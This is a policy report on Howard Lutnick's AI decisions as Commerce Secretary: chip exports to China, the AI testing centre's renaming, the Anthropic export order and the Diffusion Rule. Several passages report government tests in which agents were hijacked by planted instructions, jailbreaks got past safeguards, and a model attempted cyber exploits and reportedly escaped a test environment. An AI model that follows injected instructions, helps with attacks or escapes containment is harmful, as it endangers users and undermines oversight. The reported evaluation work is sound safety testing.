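# Howard Lutnick and the change in AI policy at the US Commerce Department

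## The Commerce Department's powers over AI and Lutnick's views on China

Howard Lutnick, an American financier, became US Secretary of Commerce in February 2025 and was still in office in early December 2026. His department tests AI models, decides which foreign buyers may receive American AI chips, and negotiates investment and trade deals with other governments. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026), he was due to testify to senators on 17 December 2026 about Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

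Lutnick came to the post from Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York financial firm. He joined as a broker in 1983 and became president and chief executive in 1991 and chairman in 1996, according to the biographical form in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025). The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 658 of the firm's employees, and he rebuilt it from about 1,000 staff to more than 14,000. Cantor held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when President Trump nominated him, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. The Senate confirmed him on 18 February 2025 by 51 votes to 45.

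### What the department controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and houses the department's AI testing centre. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST is not a regulator, and companies follow its standards because they find them useful or because customers expect it. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick proposed to treat AI as NIST had treated cybersecurity, by issuing voluntary guidance that much of the world adopted. He wanted a "light-touch model" that other countries would copy. Senator Brian Schatz asked what would replace the AI Safety Institute, since Trump had just revoked the Biden order behind it. Lutnick repeated his answer about standards, and Schatz said it was still unclear to him what the government would do instead.

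The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has stronger powers. It controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, including the processors that train and run large AI models. A company that wants to send a controlled item abroad applies to BIS for an export licence. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it, or set conditions on who may use the item and for what. The rules also cover technology, so a company may need a licence even to share controlled know-how with a foreign person inside the United States.

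The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse licences for many of them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose chips are now Nvidia's main Chinese competition, has been listed since 2019. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Listed companies can evade the restrictions by operating under new names. In written questions to the head of BIS, a member of the Senate Banking Committee complained of almost daily news about chip smugglers and blacklisted companies setting up new holding companies. In September 2025 BIS tried to address the problem with an "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed one. Within weeks the US had agreed to postpone the rule for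 a year as part of a trade truce with China. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder, 2026) describes the concession as covering thousands of Chinese firms.

The two Commerce bureaus that matter most for AI are BIS, which polices exports, and NIST, which measures the technology. For the 2027 budget, the department asked for nearly $152 million to add 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists at BIS, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would bring in far more than the agents cost. The same budget would have cut NIST by 54%, Senator Chris Van Hollen said in the session transcribed in Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*.

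The Secretary's own office runs investment and trade deals. Lutnick wrote in his April 2026 testimony that he had taken a lead role in the most important trade negotiations, and he listed six projects under a $550 billion agreement with Japan, several of them power plants. His two main tools are the threat of tariffs, which the president can impose on national security grounds after a Commerce investigation, and money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. The process can be informal. Lutnick told senators that a banker, Ken Moelis, had brought him the mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth, and that he then introduced its executives to the CHIPS team. The company got $1.6 billion in federal support and the government took a stake. Van Hollen objected to the lack of transparency and to Cantor Fitzgerald's part in arranging the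 private side of the investment, but not to the stake itself.

### Who else decides

Lutnick shares all of these powers with others, and he has said so repeatedly about China. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS shares licence applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go through a series of committees to cabinet level and then to the president. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS day to day, reports to Lutnick and makes the bureau's case to Congress. In July 2026 he asked for a 147% increase for the bureau's enforcement unit, according to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

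At the White House, Trump made the investor David Sacks his AI adviser and Michael Kratsios his science adviser. Both helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave Commerce many of its tasks. Sacks also argued publicly for selling chips to China.

Large decisions about selling chips to China have gone to the president. When the administration was considering sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip in November 2025, Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). The Daily Wire quoted him from the same interview as saying that his department would then "execute it". In April 2026 he told senators that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer handled trade with China while he concentrated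 "on the rest of the world", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). This understated his role, since a bureau in his department licenses every controlled chip that American companies sell to China.

### What Lutnick has said about China

Lutnick's confirmation hearing was on 29 January 2025, the same week that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, unsettled the American industry with a capable model that it said had cost little to train. Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Lutnick told Senator Deb Fischer that he took a "very jaundiced view of China". He said DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open models, which anyone can download, and on large numbers of Nvidia chips bought by getting around the rules. China could compete, he said, "but stop using our tools to compete with us." He told Senator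 Ted Budd that export controls without tariffs behind them were like a game of whack-a-mole, in which China finds a new way round each barrier. He also said that DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property.

Lutnick offered no evidence of theft at the hearing. Five days later, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley told him that DeepSeek had needed a large stock of Nvidia's H800 chips and possibly some of the stronger H100s. They blamed a loophole that Commerce had been slow to close. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules and could lawfully sell it to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. By the senators' account, at least part of DeepSeek's computing power came from permitted sales.

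Commerce at first acted as the hearing had suggested. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. In July the administration reversed itself, and Lutnick explained why on CNBC. The United States would not sell China its best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", but the fourth best was acceptable, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. He said China could build its own chips, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the set of chips, software, cloud services and models that a developer may rely on.

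As a second reason, he said in the same interview that American negotiators had promised to resume the sales as part of a deal on magnets, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). China dominates the processing of the rare earths used in strong magnets, and it had been restricting exports. The two reasons are somewhat inconsistent, because selling the H20 would be an odd concession if it helps the United States by making China dependent.

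The next chip was the H200, much more powerful than the H20 and second only to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In November 2025 Lutnick reportedly said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had "good reasons" for wanting to sell AI chips to China and that an "enormous number" of other people thought the idea worth considering (Gill 2025, *Lutnick Reportedly Says Nvidia CEO Has ‘Good Reasons’ To Sell AI Chips*). Trump approved the sales the following month. Lutnick later told CNBC that Trump and Huang had discussed the matter more than a dozen times. According to Asianet Newsable, Lutnick said Huang had argued that developers who learned on Chinese technology would gain the expertise to challenge American leadership, while those who worked on American systems would stay partly dependent on them.

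In his 2026 testimony Lutnick spoke less about addiction and more about limits on chip sales to China. On 10 February he said that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms that Commerce had worked out with the State Department. Asked whether he trusted China to obey them, he deferred to Trump. On 22 April he told senators that the United States was not selling its best chips to China "under any circumstance", and named Blackwell as the cutoff. He called the relationship a "delicate balance" and said the affiliates rule was a "smart thing" to consider but was part of the wider trade bargain. The next day he told the House that BIS was "the frontline" against China's attempts to get the best American technology.

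By September, Lutnick was calling the worldwide success of the American stack an "incredibly important part of my portfolio" in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that in November he warned Trump in the Oval Office that new curbs on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips would "start a trade war with China". That account is based on unnamed officials. A Commerce spokesperson disputed one part of it and did not immediately comment on the rest.

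Lutnick changed his position on whether America should help China. In January 2025 he objected both to chips obtained by evading export controls and to Meta's open models, which Chinese companies could lawfully download, and he said that America must "stop helping them". Six months later he was defending a form of help as strategy. He also came to accept the sale of more advanced chips. In July 2025 he ruled out selling the second-best chip, but by the following spring he was defending licences for the H200, which Alper and Lawder call Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, and was ruling out only the best chips. He still said he distrusted China and wanted more enforcement agents. It is hard to tell how much of the shift was his own conviction, since he presented each decision as the president's.

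### The argument for making China dependent

Supporters of chip sales to China favor selling chips that are less advanced than the best American ones but better than those Chinese companies can make in quantity. American AI companies would keep the newest processors for themselves, and Chinese buyers would still have a reason to choose Nvidia over Huawei.

The addiction Lutnick described is supposed to come from software. Programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and for the many libraries that depend on it. To move a model to Huawei's chips, engineers have to adapt and re-tune their code and learn different tools, so each year of work on CUDA makes switching harder. Huang has pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and he told an interviewer that it would be "a mistake" not to have them build on American technology, as Fortune (2025) reported.

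Every Chinese order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei loses. Huawei needs the money to develop its next chip and the users to find faults in its software. Sacks made this point when H20 sales resumed, calling the H20 a "deprecated chip" and saying that America should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). If this strategy works, Huawei stays behind, American companies earn revenue to spend on research, and Washington controls a supply that it could later cut off.

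Lutnick used two measures of "below the best" in one interview. "Fourth best" ranks a chip within Nvidia's range, so the permitted chip improves whenever Nvidia's range does, whatever China can make. "One step ahead" compares the chip with what China can produce. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, urged him to use only the second measure. The committee accepted the aim of making China dependent on American technology, but wanted to give China much less computing power to achieve it. It proposed selling chips no more than marginally better than the best that China could produce at commercial scale, and holding China's total computing power to 10% of the American level. The cap matters because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

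Other critics reject the trade altogether, because Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, and quoted his own confirmation testimony. House members made the same point about the H200 in a January 2026 letter from the Office of Representative Amo (2026), saying that export controls were one reason China could not produce the advanced chips its AI industry needed. A further letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, warned that H200s would strengthen Chinese companies at the expense of American ones and could be used for surveillance and by the military. If these critics are right, a sale immediately gives China the computing power it needs, in return for a dependence that may never be useful.

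Defenders answer that the shortage is exaggerated. Huang, who had a large commercial interest in being believed, said that China already had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. White House officials reportedly reached a similar view by comparing whole systems. They found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips, and expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) questioned that reasoning in December, noting that Huawei gets its results by linking ever more of its less capable chips. The CloudMatrix 384 uses 384 processors and the NVL72 uses 72, so a Chinese company can match an American system this way only if Huawei can make more than five times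 as many chips. The officials' argument therefore depends mostly on their production estimate.

The reply also weakens the argument it is meant to support. If Huawei's systems equal Nvidia's best, an H200 adds little to China's strength, but Chinese developers have a good alternative and less reason to stay with CUDA. If Huawei is well behind, it is plausible that Chinese developers would depend on Nvidia, but also that the sales would strengthen China. The case for the sales therefore requires Huawei to be close enough to threaten Nvidia's market but far enough behind that customers still prefer Nvidia. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a narrow basis for a lasting policy.

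The remaining objection is that Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington sells. China had been trying to do so for years, and Lutnick's choice of words seems to have helped it along. Chinese leaders found the "addicted" remark insulting, and officials told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to the Financial Times reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. Lutnick himself told senators in April 2026 that Chinese cloud companies wanted H200s and that the central government had not let them buy any, because it wanted their investment to go to domestic chips. (Huang had said in March that both governments had given their approval, and the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026) asked Lutnick to explain the difference.)

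The same testimony gives some support to those who favour sales. If Chinese companies wanted the chips and only their government stood in the way, then Nvidia's hardware and software did appeal to them, and a US ban would have meant that Beijing didn't have to block the chips itself. But China can become dependent on the chips only if people there use them, and by Lutnick's account, the Chinese government was blocking the H200 nine months after he described the strategy on television.

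## From the AI Safety Institute to federal limits on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department was already testing AI models when Lutnick arrived. The Biden administration had announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to write standards for testing AI, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study the risks. Its initial budget was only $10 million, though more than 280 organisations joined its consortium, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release.

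That November the institute and its British counterpart published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and these worked in most cases. Anthropic kept selling the model, and the testers noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. Nineteen months later, the same department responded very differently to a suspected jailbreak of another Anthropic model.

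### What Lutnick changed in June 2025

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". At a gala in Washington that evening, he proposed letting allies invest in American-run data centres. He also described the new centre as somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

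His complaint does not fit the institute well, because its guidance was voluntary and it tested models under agreements that the companies had chosen to sign. Lutnick did not name a standard that had held anyone back. He may have been thinking of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to Commerce, but Trump had revoked that order in January. The body that Lutnick replaced the institute with was also voluntary in practice.

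Like the institute, the centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers, help write guidelines and test models for dangerous capabilities. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all of which had also concerned the institute. The centre lost the word "safety" from its name and no longer worked on authenticating AI-generated content.

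Lutnick gave the centre a larger role in competition with other countries. It was to compare American models with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check those systems for back doors and "malign foreign influence". It was also to represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These last duties are an odd fit for a testing body, because foreign governments might reasonably ask whether a centre charged with promoting American AI can judge it neutrally.

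Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought the remaining question was whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority. But in an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all."

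Carson was right about the testing, which continued, but Carvao described the centre's purpose more accurately. Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, listed five focus areas in a presentation that March (NIST, 2026): the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, strategic competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Tests for biological weapons could fall under secure deployment, but they were no longer listed separately.

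### Tests of Chinese and American models

The centre's best-known early work was its evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025. It compared three of the Chinese company's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

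The differences in security were much larger. One set of tests measured how often AI agents were hijacked, meaning they followed malicious instructions they came across during an ordinary task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were hijacked 12 times as often as those running on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

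The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from one jailbreaking technique. American models that resist it may fail against others. Outsiders also can't fully repeat tests that use private benchmarks. The evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek had put less work into safeguards, and weaker evidence that American models were safe.

The centre evaluated more Chinese models in 2026, starting with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. In July it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI. They gave the model offensive cyber tasks to see whether its safeguards would stop it. The safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to the passage quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). This finding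 gives little information about how often the model succeeded. In August, according to the same letter, a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

Meanwhile, American developers were giving the centre more access. On 5 May 2026 Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreements covered testing before and after release, as well as joint research, and built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to suit Lutnick's directives.

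Commerce then took its page about the agreements offline, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. This did not itself cancel the agreements, but it made it harder for the public to know what companies had agreed to when they volunteered their models, which the centre depends on them to do.

### Three leaders in four months and a third name

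In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed after four days in charge of the centre. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick in August that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the centre's acting head.

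Early in the letter, Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, but in his questions he referred to reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. Burns's case is clearer, though the motive Khanna suggests is still an inference.

Over the same months the White House took over much of the policy on testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump gave the main responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity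 and Infrastructure Security Agency. Commerce, acting through NIST, was among those to be consulted.

Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about the pause in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed the letter to two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, although the centre belonged to Lutnick's department.

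The pause cannot have covered everything, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, within the 60 days that Trump had allowed for setting up the new testing process. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction. Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for those findings, and the DeepSeek evaluation had included them. If he was right, the centre had dropped a task that both Lutnick and the White House had given it.

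The change of name to CAISSI came from a largely unrelated order. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The official reason was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise" of the technology (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). NIST updated its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September.

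The centre most likely changed its name in the following two weeks, since Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page described the centre's duties in almost the same words used in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A more important report came on 12 October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems of coordination with Commerce. Both officials were anonymous, and each account suits the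 side it came from. By both accounts, Lutnick was sharing control by about April, the month in which Burns lost the job. Trump had also just put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as head of a new group, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The centre was still part of NIST and publishing in early December. NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives to someone attempting a task. It had also issued practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. This is close to the technical work that Lutnick said in June 2025 he wanted. Decisions about what to do with a dangerous model were now made outside the centre, and Lutnick had made one himself in June 2026, using a different power.

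### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm on 12 June, it received a letter from Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a Commerce licence, and warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report. The ban also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

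Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted at the time. Anthropic nevertheless switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it had to do so to be sure of complying. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and presumably no quick way to tell which were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

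#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The government can apply these controls to goods and technology that ordinarily need no licence. They are meant for cases where the danger depends on who uses an item and for what, and a model good at finding software flaws is a plausible example.

The order was still a new use of export controls. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described it as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. One difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing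 power over the internet was a service that its rules did not generally cover. Commerce could reply that the rules also restrict Americans' support for foreign military intelligence, and that such support can include services.

That reply would not explain how broad the order was. A rule about hostile intelligence services might justify blocking users in China or Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered a hospital in Canada and a French engineer in Anthropic's office. The government may have thought that an adversary could reach the model through anyone, but that would include American users, whom the order did not restrict.

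It was also in tension with the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier. Trump had written in section 3(c) that nothing in his testing scheme should be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. The two did not strictly conflict, because that clause limited only the powers created by the same section, and Lutnick was using older ones. But a developer that had read the order as a promise that releases would not need permission had good reason to feel misled.

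#### The dispute over the reasons

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything.

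A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak trivial, but its argument is the more specific of the two, and outsiders could check part of it by giving the same code to other models. It is also consistent with the AI Safety Institute's 2024 finding that common jailbreaks beat the safeguards of a much weaker model, which nobody proposed withdrawing. The best objection to that comparison is that a jailbroken chatbot in 2024 could do little damage to a well-defended network, while by 2026 models were far better at hacking. That would be a reason for the government to act on weaker evidence than before. The official's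 complaint about recklessness is harder to reconcile with the law Lutnick cited, because export controls are supposed to depend on the technology and its likely users, and a company's carelessness doesn't show that its software is dangerous.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not think the government had followed such a process.

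#### The end of the controls

The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government sent Anthropic another letter, allowing it to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The reversal suggests that the government either decided the danger was smaller than it had feared or was satisfied with what Anthropic had done in the meantime. It didn't settle the legal questions, so a future secretary could try to impose similar controls.

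#### Whether the order fits Lutnick's position of 2025

A year earlier, Lutnick had accused his predecessors of using national security as a cover for restricting innovators. On a plain reading of his words, he did the same when he cited national security, without giving Anthropic the details, to impose a tighter restriction than anything the AI Safety Institute had done.

A more generous reading is that Lutnick wanted few rules for American companies at home and firm control over what foreigners get, which would be consistent with both the statement of June 2025 and the letter. In that statement he also said that commercial AI must remain "secure to our national security standards", and he kept cybersecurity among the centre's priorities. He had also told senators that foreign rivals should not use American tools to compete with America.

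The order is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's hope that the world would come to depend on American technology. Foreign companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening, and nobody would tell them why. Within weeks, those that wanted a supplier Washington could not cut off had an alternative in Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released openly. According to an assessment by Lutnick's own department, Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

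## From the AI Diffusion Rule to deals with governments and companies

Lutnick restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models with a letter to one company. In its last week in office, the Biden administration had tried to control foreign access to advanced chips and models with a general rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but exceptions would have covered most orders. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

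### How the Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau kept its existing strict rules for China, Russia, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. All other countries, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), were in the middle group.

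BIS limited the middle group by total processing performance (TPP), a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800. The table shows the limits for the UAE, using the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) and the chip equivalents in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

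| Buyer in the UAE | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if the UAE signed an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One "national" trusted operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
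| One "universal" trusted operator | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power | depends on the company |

A hospital in Abu Dhabi could have bought 500 chips without a licence, and they would not have counted towards the national cap. If two Emirati cloud companies had then each ordered 30,000, BIS would normally have approved the first order. It would have refused the second because that would have taken the country's total to 60,000. If the Emirati government had agreed to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's, the cap could have doubled, leaving room for both orders.

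A company with larger plans could have applied to become a national trusted operator, whose chips would not have counted towards the cap. It would have had to pass yearly security audits, report its chips and customers twice a year, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. It would also have needed a way to show that the chips had not left the country, such as measuring how quickly they responded to nearby servers.

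Universal status was for companies based in the United States or a partner country. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE and up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and would normally refuse one to a company based outside the partner countries. An American company could still store its own model in a secure data centre in the UAE and sell access to it there. The control didn't cover models whose weights anyone could download. Its threshold rose with the best of those models, so it would not restrict a closed model that was no more capable than them.

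BIS justified covering the whole world mainly as a way to prevent diversion. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. If the United States required licences only for countries where it had caught smugglers, others could set up companies elsewhere. A worldwide requirement would also have let BIS see where the large clusters were and who owned them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the timing by pointing to a "critical time window" in the competition with China, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.

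Opponents replied that the United States was insulting friendly countries and giving them a reason to buy from Huawei. They argued that a government that wants 200,000 chips but can buy only 50,000 will look for another supplier, and its engineers may keep using that supplier's software afterwards. This was plausible for the UAE but mattered much less for most buyers, because the White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under the small-order exception.

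The argument also depended on Huawei having enough chips to export. In June 2025 BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. If his estimate was right, partners could not have bought many chips from Huawei in 2025, though they might have later in the decade.

### A rescission that took eighteen months

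Two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the requirements would have stifled American innovation and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS had also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

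BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. They warned companies against letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, described smugglers' tactics, and set out the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The guidance on Chinese chips named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and applied to foreigners as well as Americans, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The three documents had some legal force, though they were not regulations. Many export rules apply only to a seller who knows of a problem, and a company that had received the warnings would find it harder to plead ignorance, as Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explained.

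The Huawei guidance is in some tension with the diplomatic reason for dropping the rule. Commerce worried that countries short of American chips would turn to Huawei, while also warning them that using Huawei's chips could break American law.

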